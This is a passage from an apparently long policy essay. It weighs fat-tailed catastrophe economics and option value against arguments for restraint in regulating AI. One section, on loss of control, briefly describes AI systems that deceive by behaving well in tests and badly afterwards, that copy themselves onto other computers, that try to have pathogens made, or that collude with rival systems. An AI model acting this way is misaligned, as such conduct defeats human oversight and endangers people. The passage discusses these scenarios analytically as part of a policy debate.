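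∫ kC^(k−1) × C^(−n) dC, from c to 1, = k/(k − n) × (1 − c^(k−n))

for k different from n. As c approaches zero, this settles down to a finite number only if k exceeds n. The table uses n = 2.

| Cutoff c | Chance of an outcome below c, if k = 1.5 | Average marginal utility, k = 1.5 | Average marginal utility, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 2.97 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 297 | 3.00 |
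| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 billion | 2,997 | 3.00 |

The cutoff hardly matters when k = 3, but it determines the result when k = 1.5. In that case, outcomes between 0.0001 and 0.01 have a combined chance of just under 1 in 1,000, yet they contribute 270 of the 297. An analyst who dropped them as too unlikely would understate the value of protection elevenfold, while lowering the cutoff by another factor of 100 would multiply that value by about ten. Weitzman's version is more extreme because he puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes the average infinite for any n above zero.

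### What Weitzman concluded

Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known limit. He thought anyone who bases a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy on the middle of the distribution should have to explain why the tail can be ignored. He wanted economists to spend less effort refining their central estimates and more studying the worst cases and emergency responses to them, such as geoengineering. He also wanted them to stop presenting their results as accurate and objective.

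He said he was not concluding that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change, but he did not work out how much it should spend. He warned against both abandoning cost-benefit analysis and carrying on as if nothing had changed.

He also did not think that every imaginable catastrophe deserved the same treatment. He considered asteroids less worrying because astronomers know roughly how often they hit the Earth. Taleb and his colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, but he was less worried about them because countless combinations of genes have already been through natural selection and the modified plants seem unlikely to outcompete wild ones. For climate change, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures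 "unbelievably crude".

### Whether infinite value means unlimited spending

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts criticisms of the theorem by whether they target its relevance to policy, its fat tails or its utility function. He finds that only the criticisms of the utility function succeed.

Nordhaus complained that no policy follows from the theorem. It gives the value of the first unit of protection, and an infinite value for that unit does not justify unlimited spending. In the simplified model with k = 1.5 and n = 2, people who care equally about both dates and can store consumption with complete safety should put aside about 28% of what they have today. Once they have stored that much, future consumption can no longer come close to zero, so further saving is no longer extraordinarily valuable. The economist Larry Karp showed that with safe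 storage a society would never set aside more than half of what it has today.

Millner answers that nobody can store consumption safely against climate change. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the tail may still be fat after the policy. Using the damage curve from Nordhaus's own climate model and a tail derived from climate physics, he found that the expected loss would still be infinite for any n above 1.5 if carbon dioxide stabilised at twice its pre-industrial level. This is a good answer as far as it goes, but it makes the theorem's relevance depend on the policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again if a measure removes the worst outcomes, but may not if it only makes them rarer.

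### Whether the tails are fat enough

Climate physics gives one reason to expect a fat tail. In a model that Millner describes, doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 1.2/(1 − f)°C, where f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice. An f of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C, so modest uncertainty about f produces a long tail of possible warming.

Nordhaus thought Weitzman had exaggerated that tail. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, but combining independent studies should give a more precise estimate than a typical single study. Nordhaus also used temperature and carbon dioxide records from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Millner adds that Weitzman's fat tail depends on how he represented ignorance before seeing any data, and that another respectable method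 would have produced a thin tail.

But the theorem is about consumption, so a limit on temperature does not settle the matter. Christopher Costello and colleagues found that people would pay only 3% to 5% of consumption to avoid all the damage, with warming capped at either 20°C or 50°C. Conte and Kelly note, however, that this result assumes 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of output. Weitzman thought that 10°C to 20°C might destroy the planet as we know it. If consumption can reach zero at some finite temperature, the theorem still applies under any cap above that temperature.

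Nordhaus therefore looked at consumption more directly, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2 and judged that the theorem would apply only if n were at least 4, which he considered unusually high. This evidence is useful but not very reassuring, because his estimate of the exponent drops to about 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70%, and Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists commonly use values of n from 2 to 5. People in the countries he studied could also trade with, borrow from and flee to places that were not collapsing, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

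Nordhaus also argues that, whatever the shape of the tail, people can change course if the climate turns out to be extremely sensitive, because they will see temperatures rising fast over the next fifty years. Conte and Kelly describe several attempts to test this. In a model by Kelly and Tan, a planner who learns from each year's temperatures should cut emissions more at first than one who already knows how sensitive the climate is, but learning shrinks the tail considerably within a few decades. Hwang and colleagues found that correction was still possible when learning was slower. Weitzman had already replied that the climate takes centuries to respond fully to past emissions, so some of the damage may be unavoidable by the time people notice it. Correction works if the warning comes early enough to act on, which may be true of climate change but not of every catastrophe.

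### What a civilization is worth

In Nordhaus's best-known example, people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. If marginal utility is C^(−2) with no floor, they should pay even at collision odds of 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it would be foolish to do so.

The example defeats the theorem in its infinite form, but Weitzman's floor already avoids this absurdity. When n is 2, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a chance p of destruction is

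pλ/(1 + pλ)

If λ is 1,000, the world consumes $100 trillion a year and the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, this comes to about $10 million. But in Weitzman's own example, with the same λ and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, it comes to 83% of all consumption. That share falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000.

Robert Pindyck proposed limiting marginal utility directly, and showed that a thin-tailed danger can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose one danger has a 2% chance of reducing consumption to 0.1, while another has a 0.5% chance of reducing it to 0.1 and a 0.5% chance of reducing it to 0.001. Without a limit, average marginal utility is about 3 for the first danger and 5,000 for the second. If marginal utility can never exceed 100, the averages are about 3 and 2. Both levels of loss now have the same marginal utility, so only the chance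 of disaster affects the ranking. This is a real objection to the idea that fat tails always call for more caution, but, as Conte and Kelly note, the ranking now depends on the limit.

Millner prefers a smooth formula in which marginal utility is proportional to (ν + C/n)^(−n), which stays finite at zero consumption if ν is positive. In his example, the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little after that. If ν is above 1, the tail no longer dominates. Conte and Kelly report that some studies of people's behaviour put ν far above 1, but others find negative values.

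Low spending on asteroid defence does not prove that society places a low value on survival. Millner shows that even if everybody's utility has a lower limit, the total for society may not, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum. Whether they should dominate it is an ethical question. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, raises similar doubts about the value of statistical civilization. Inferring the value of a life from the risks people accept at work or on the road is already controversial, and nobody has established that a civilization is worth only the sum of the lives in it.

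The choice of floor has large practical effects. Newbold and Daigneault, whose work Conte and Kelly summarise, found that people should pay 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming if consumption could never fall below 0.5% of its present level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth. Frank reports calculations by Simon Dietz, who assumed that climate change could destroy at most 99% of consumption. If the world stabilised its greenhouse gases, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $224 or $378, depending on how Dietz treated risk and the future. The US government had obtained about $43 from the same model, partly because it used higher discount rates. Discounting still matters a good deal in these results, although Weitzman expected the tail to overshadow it.

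None of this matters much if protection is cheap. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that a carbon-free economy would cost 7.4% of world output. At that price, a society willing to pay 10% would make the same choice as one willing to pay any amount. The theorem's critics have shown that it does not justify unlimited spending, but a willingness to pay a large finite sum may be enough to justify the policy.

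### Several catastrophes at once

Other dangers besides climate change might also justify spending a tenth of the world's income. Sunstein worried that a society might spend everything on preventing one catastrophe and have nothing left for the others. Martin and Pindyck show that a milder version of this problem arises in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without fat tails.

In their simplest example, two future catastrophes are certain unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Welfare is the sum of −1/C for the two dates, so n is again 2.

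| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project is worth its cost when considered separately. People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe with the other still to come, and prevention costs only 35%. Yet the best policy is to prevent one and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so another sacrifice hurts more, and they also have less to fear from the future. They would then pay only 33% for the second project, which is less than the 35% it costs.

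The example also shows that facing one danger raises the value of preventing another. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would pay at most 33% of their consumption to prevent it, so they should not prevent it at a cost of 35%. When a second catastrophe also threatens, people can expect to be poorer in the future, so the consumption they would save by preventing the first is worth more.

Martin and Pindyck also model many kinds of catastrophe that strike repeatedly and at random. Measured in utility, the benefits of preventing them add up while the costs multiply, so a society that has decided to prevent one should demand a higher ratio of benefit to cost before preventing the next. In one example, with relative risk aversion of 3, preventing the first catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while preventing the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. The second would be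 worth preventing on its own, but once society has prevented the first, preventing the second is worth only 4.3%. That is less than its 10% cost, so society should not prevent it.

Many small projects can have the same effect. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should carry out 17 of them when n is 2 and only 9 when n is 3, even if more are available. Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake, because two cheaper projects together may be better than one expensive one. Society has to compare whole sets of projects to be sure of choosing the best set.

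In a rough application to seven dangers, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck found that society should prevent five. The list changes with society's patience and aversion to risk, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates. AI was not among the seven. Adding it would raise the value of preventing the others, but measures against AI risk would also compete with the rest for money. That competition matters only when the total cost is large. If all the worthwhile measures together cost 1% or 2% of consumption, regulators can safely judge them one at a time.

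### From climate change to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers that might be comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among his exotic examples, but neither applied the theorem to either danger.

The argument from fat-tailed losses applies fairly directly to some of the harms people fear from AI. A pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen could kill thousands of people or billions, and death tolls from past epidemics have a very fat tail. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) estimates that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

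Human extinction differs from fat-tailed losses because it has only one possible size. The main unknown is its probability, since there is no damage curve to extrapolate and no tail of ever larger losses.

This removes an important step from Weitzman's argument. In his model, doubt about the width of the curve raises the expected loss, because wide curves add more to it than narrow ones take away. Doubt about a single probability has no such effect. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% has the same expected loss as someone who is sure that it is 1%. Vague probabilities are therefore a reason for extra caution about extinction only if regulators are averse to ambiguity itself, as maxmin expected utility assumes.

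Doubt about the probability of extinction does make the danger hard to dismiss. Suppose a regulator gives equal weight to an expert who puts the probability at 1 in a million and one who puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 0.5%, almost all of it from the second expert's estimate. To bring the average down to 1 in 100,000, the regulator would have to be more than 99.9% confident that the second expert was wrong. But there is no record of extinctions to show how much weight each expert deserves, so the choice of probability is arbitrary, as Weitzman found the choice of floor to be.

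The value of civilization matters as much for AI as for climate change. The table applies Weitzman's formula to a single period in which extinction has probability p. It shows the largest share of that period's consumption worth giving up to remove the danger.

| Chance of extinction p | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
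| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

A λ of 100 reflects roughly what people now alive would pay to protect their own lives. It gives no separate weight to the people who would never be born. Millner points out that economic models of catastrophe usually let consumption fall towards zero but ignore the deaths this would involve. In effect, they judge an outcome by the average welfare of whoever is alive, which gives little guidance if everyone is dead. Adding up everyone's welfare instead could make extinction an enormous loss, because the total would include all future generations. Millner favours subtracting a fixed amount for each life before adding, which makes the loss smaller. Economists cannot choose between these rules by collecting more data.

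Regulators may not need to choose if the measure is cheap. By the same formula, a rule that costs 1% of consumption is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 10,000 when λ is 100, or 1 in 100,000 when λ is 1,000. For a rule that costs 30%, the required reductions are about 1 in 230 and 1 in 2,300. People who disagree widely about AI might all accept the cheap rule if they had some reason to think it would work. The expensive rule would require much closer agreement about the danger and what is at stake, including the growth AI might bring.

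## The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint doubt that regulators can tell which rules will be useful enough to justify their cost before there is evidence of harm. These advocates need not believe that AI is safe. They make several separate arguments, and some are much stronger against broad regulation than against narrow rules for the most dangerous steps.

### Regulation has dangers too

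Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Such a rule calls for strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation creates plausible risks of its own, so the rule forbids regulation as well. Sunstein accepts weak versions of precaution, such as the Rio Declaration's.

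Lengthy drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but delay good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Expensive rules can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. The size of this effect is disputed, but Sunstein cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost leads to one death. A proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost about $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than 100 lives a year. On those estimates, the expense alone would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year, so the rule might have caused more deaths than it prevented.

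This is a good objection to strong precaution, but it counts equally against restraint as a general rule. If every option carries some danger, permitting a technology does too, and regulators have to compare the dangers. Sunstein accepts this and suggests that a sensible version of the precautionary principle would weigh the risks while giving unlikely catastrophes careful attention.

How a rule's side effects compare with the harm it prevents depends on how much the rule restricts. The side effects of the arsenic limit were about as large as its possible benefits. A month of safety tests before the release of a frontier model would do as much harm as an engineered pandemic only if the tests had extremely large side effects. But a ten-year halt to AI development could plausibly lead to a great many deaths if AI would otherwise have sped up the discovery of medicines.

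### What regulators cannot know in advance

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it consists of local and temporary facts known only to the people on the spot. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about safety in *Searching for Safety*, saying that people discover dangers by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes. He called requiring proof of safety before anyone may try something "trial without error", and thought it would prevent people from learning what they needed to know. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes how a decentralised society lets large numbers of people take small risks. Some of them are harmed, but society learns about the hazard before committing to a response.

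Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that regulators can prevent a harm only if they know what it will be, how probable it is and which remedy would work without making matters worse. Often nobody can know all this. The alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and competent organisations. The article quotes a calculation that a 15% rise in income reduces the risks facing a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

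*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) applies the argument to generative AI. Risk management suits older software, which engineers built to precise specifications, but generative models produce endlessly varied output, and people use them within social systems that nobody fully understands. So regulators cannot write rules against outcomes no one has foreseen. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and favours rules for particular uses and ways to compensate victims, such as insurance.

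Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Wildavsky himself agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

Most uses of AI are small trials in Wildavsky's sense. A hospital that finds a diagnostic tool unreliable can stop using it, and other hospitals can learn from the failure. Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is different because once others have copied them, the developer cannot recall them. The knowledge argument is therefore strong against detailed rules for thousands of uses, but weak against a rule for a few irreversible steps. Howell's version is also weaker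 against rules on widely anticipated dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because regulators can test models for those.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), the engineer Anthony Finkelstein, who blogs as prof serious, worries that a widely publicised fear may become a fixed legal constraint before anyone understands how the harm would happen or how large it would be. Restrictions can also prevent the experiments that would show whether the fear was justified. Regulators then cite the remaining uncertainty as a reason to keep the restrictions. Even if they later repeal the rule, engineers may have designed a generation of systems around it, and those designs are harder to undo than the rule.

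*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. It gives examples of how a law's categories can be too crude. A law might class all AI used in insurance as "high-risk", although the work ranges from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. A law that recognises only "fully automated" decisions and decisions with a human in the loop would discourage companies from inventing better kinds of supervision in between.

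Public-choice economists, who assume that people pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets, expect established firms to exploit such rules. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process economists call regulatory capture. The firms that gain are few and well organised, while the losers include the founders of companies that never start. Suppose that complying with a licensing law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 40% for a competitor with sales of $50 million. Firms seeking this kind of protection can appeal to precaution. Sunstein notes that European farmers have done so against American competitors who rely more on genetically modified crops.

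But established firms also lobby against rules they dislike. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that self-interested companies were among the opponents of California's AI safety bill. The theory of capture therefore predicts missing rules as well as bad ones. Legislators can also reduce the burden on small competitors by exempting them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It notes that most attempts to regulate AI safety have included exceptions to protect open-source projects, and it expects corporate systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. Such exemptions are safe only until small developers can build the dangerous systems, which will happen sooner as training gets cheaper.

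Finkelstein wants governments to do more than wait. He proposes an observatory with access to data and to reports of accidents and near misses, and with enough technical expertise to interpret them. It would pass its findings directly to authorities that could order changes to a system or restrict a use. Those authorities could act on evidence from tests and near misses, before anyone was hurt.

This proposal is already precautionary, since it allows restrictions before harm occurs. Finkelstein differs from stronger advocates of precaution mainly in the evidence he requires. He accepts a predicted failure with a credible technical basis as grounds for restriction, but rejects conjecture about abilities that nobody can yet assess. His observatory would probably also need some early legislation, because companies may not volunteer the data.

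### Restrictions that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to some AI regulation on principle. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that requires a licence to develop AI has to justify itself to the people it restricts in a way that a government funding safety research does not. They report that many of the scholars who opposed California's bill did so because they found its justification unconvincing and thought the state was exceeding its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the probability estimates often used to justify such laws have any sound basis.

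Their May 2026 sequel, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The justification should also be stronger if a less restrictive alternative exists.

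Encryption is their main historical example. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. In another example, the first draft of a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

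Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they underestimated its value to everyone else. They could make the same mistake with AI. However, the government was able to reverse its mistake on encryption, whereas nobody could reverse an engineered pandemic. Advocates of precaution argue that restrictions in general can be reversed.

The principle about controversial beliefs is hard to apply. People who live near a dangerous factory have not agreed to the danger, and they can reasonably reject the owner's belief that it is safe. If a technology could kill people who never use it, allowing it needs a justification, just as restricting it does. The AI Futures Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, and asks whether rules for that purpose would pass their own test.

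Citizens can also examine a justification that doesn't include a probability. If government scientists reported a grave danger they could not quantify, as in an example of Tokson's, an agency could publish their reasoning and test results for opponents to challenge.

The three marks can help in writing such rules. A law that a legislature has debated and passed avoids the third mark, and published evidence of a dangerous ability weakens the first. Whether the second applies depends on the danger. If a terrorist misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible, but if a company loses control of its own AI system, the company is the obvious party to regulate.

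### Resilience or a single chokepoint

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through a treaty, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think this worked as well as it did because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. They expect the government's demands to grow as the technology spreads, and they challenge supporters of controls to say where those demands would stop.

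They prefer defences at the places where attacks would do harm. The internet created new dangers, such as worms that spread from computer to computer. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could freely obtain these tools, but defenders benefited too, because they had better access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. Such measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

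Relying on one chokepoint also risks sudden failure. If somebody steals a restricted model or discovers a much cheaper way to train one, the control stops working, and a society that has neglected its other defences is exposed. The 2025 essay adds that restrictions would concentrate the market, so a flaw in one widely used model could affect many products at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every control. They see voluntary testing before release as one of the less extraordinary interventions and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They consider export controls on AI chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but not an effective way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They also accept that limiting access to advanced systems may help in the short run.

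If controls can provide a delay of only a few months, its value depends on how defenders use it. In an invented example, a new model can find serious flaws in hospital computers. Attackers obtain a similar model after four months, but hospitals need nine months to repair their systems.

| Policy | Attackers catch up after | Hospitals are ready after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
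| Controls delay attackers by three months | 7 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| Investment speeds up repairs by three months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Both | 7 months | 6 months | None |

Controls and investment are equally useful here, and hospitals are fully protected only if the government uses both. Investment also makes the repaired systems safer from other attackers. But the 2026 essay admits that the US federal government has a poor record of carrying out such investment. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can impose restrictions on a few companies. If nobody is building the defences, the prospect of resilience is a poor reason to leave a dangerous technology unrestricted.

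### Whether resilience works against loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences would protect people from AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions. They also expect organisations to give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early and its owners would redesign it. They consider deception, in which a system behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, an engineering problem that better AI can help to detect.

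The AI Futures Project doubts that adoption is so careful. In 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions to approve it. It thinks the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that AI companies themselves will be the first to give advanced AI real responsibility.

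The group's more basic objection is that security measures alone cannot be relied on against a sufficiently capable opponent. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Organisations that face hostile spies need to make sure that their own staff are loyal as well as securing their computers. In the same way, the group argues, people facing AI much more capable than themselves would need it not to want to harm them. The group accepts that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they gain time.

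Resilience should therefore help against some kinds of loss of control. An AI system of modest ability that tried to copy itself onto other computers would need security flaws to exploit, and the repairs that stop human hackers would also hinder it. A system that tried to have a pathogen made would face the same DNA-order screening that a terrorist would.

However, defenders may lack two advantages they have in the misuse case. In the hospital example, they gain time because the developer has the new ability before attackers do, but they have no such head start if the developer's newest system is itself the danger. They would also need AI they could trust. The AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, and it describes a scenario in which American and Chinese systems built to oppose each other make a deal instead. It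 allows that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned.

Some resilience measures could make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models partly because both prevent a few companies from holding too much power. They concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for competition policy, but a government cannot retrieve the copies of an open model if it changes its mind.

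The two sides still agree on much, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies". They disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and how soon. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a sudden takeoff.

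### From ignorance to safety, or to danger

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can settle such questions in advance. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he points out that no one foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that people who argue about the future for long enough will tend to become too pessimistic, because disaster is easy to describe and the ways a society might adapt are complicated.

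Cowen also argues that restraint would not preserve the relative safety that the United States has enjoyed during decades without radical technological change. He thinks that period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so refusing AI would mean facing an unpredictable future without its benefits, which might include help with other existential risks. He also sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation and expects that an American pause would give China the lead. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI safer and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen complains that people who worry about AI are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

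The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, no one would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander considers several ways to make Cowen's argument work. The first is to argue that inventions have a good record, since none of the hundred or so major ones has wiped out humanity. But one could equally argue that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, and one cannot tell from the record alone which comparison is right. The second is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction a 1% chance, but that probability depends on how finely one divides the list. The third is to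 assume that anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they treated a lack of studies as a reason to doubt that the virus spread between people.

This reply refutes the inference from ignorance to safety, but not Cowen's point about alternatives, which requires only that a world without AI would also be dangerous and unpredictable. Still, governments have options between stopping AI and letting it proceed unrestricted, such as testing a model before its release or restricting one dangerous ability. Cowen's argument does little to show whether those measures would help.

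Alexander's reply also defeats the opposite step, from ignorance to danger. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This runs into his own objection to counting futures. If the possibilities are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, great prosperity and little change, it gets a third. Ignorance cannot show which list to use. (Alexander's own estimate of 33% does not rely on this rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.)

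Breaking the problem into steps does not remove the difficulty. Suppose four barriers stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If they always fail together, it is 50%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) argues that in a state of indifference the probability of doom is higher than it first appears, because of how such barriers are related. But saying how they are related requires some knowledge of AI, so this is no longer an argument from ignorance alone.

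Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more careful distinction than Cowen does. They call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is really zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative, also depends on facts that forecasters do not know. Even if the distinction holds, it supports doing more research, but it supports waiting only if that research is likely to finish in time.

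*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest argument for precaution. It holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautionary measures. This argument supports research and cheap precautions but not an expensive restriction, because a lack of confidence in survival is compatible with anything from a negligible danger to a near-certain one. Opponents could also say that they lack confidence that humanity can survive its other problems without advanced AI.

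Ignorance can still legitimately affect people's priorities. Ben Garfinkel, posting under the name bgarfinkel on the same forum, suggests that people may reasonably give several unfamiliar dangers about a 10% chance each when they first hear of them. Careful study would make most of those dangers look less serious. A danger that researchers cannot study well keeps its original 10%, so it may top the list simply because it is hard to analyse. Garfinkel thinks this may be true of misaligned AI, but that people could still be rational to worry about it most, because they cannot rule out that understanding it better would worry them more. This reasoning depends heavily on the initial 10%, and Garfinkel notes that some people seem to start near 50%, while he and others start low and expect to be argued upwards.

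## The case for rules that change as evidence arrives

Regulators can often decide some questions about a technology now and leave the rest until they know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for decisions about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who leaves an ancient forest standing can still clear it next year, but cannot restore it once it is cleared. If people may learn in the meantime how much the forest is worth, clearing it now removes the chance to use that knowledge. They concluded that planners should count this loss against development. The argument applies even to a planner who does not mind risk, so it does not depend on maximin or any special aversion to bad outcomes.

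In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor does something similar by buying land with gold that is too expensive to mine. If mining gets cheaper, the owner can dig, and if it doesn't, the owner loses only the price of the land. A regulator might acquire its option by funding research or temporarily limiting a technology.

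### What waiting is worth

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it after deployment. It brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Deploying it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours deployment over doing nothing.

Now suppose that by waiting one period the regulator is certain to learn whether the technology is safe, and that a gain one period later is worth 0.9 times as much as a gain today. The regulator will deploy the technology if it proves safe and abandon it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55. Waiting reduces the value of the gains by a tenth but removes the possible loss entirely.

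The truth may not emerge, however. Let q be the chance that the regulator learns it while waiting. If the regulator learns nothing, it deploys a period late on the same odds as before. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (9.5q + 4.5(1 − q)) = 4.05 + 4.5q

This exceeds 4.5 whenever q is above 10%, so even a modest chance of an answer justifies the delay. The 10% threshold depends heavily on the chance of danger.

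| Chance of danger | Value of deploying now | Waiting is better if the chance of learning the truth exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 99% |
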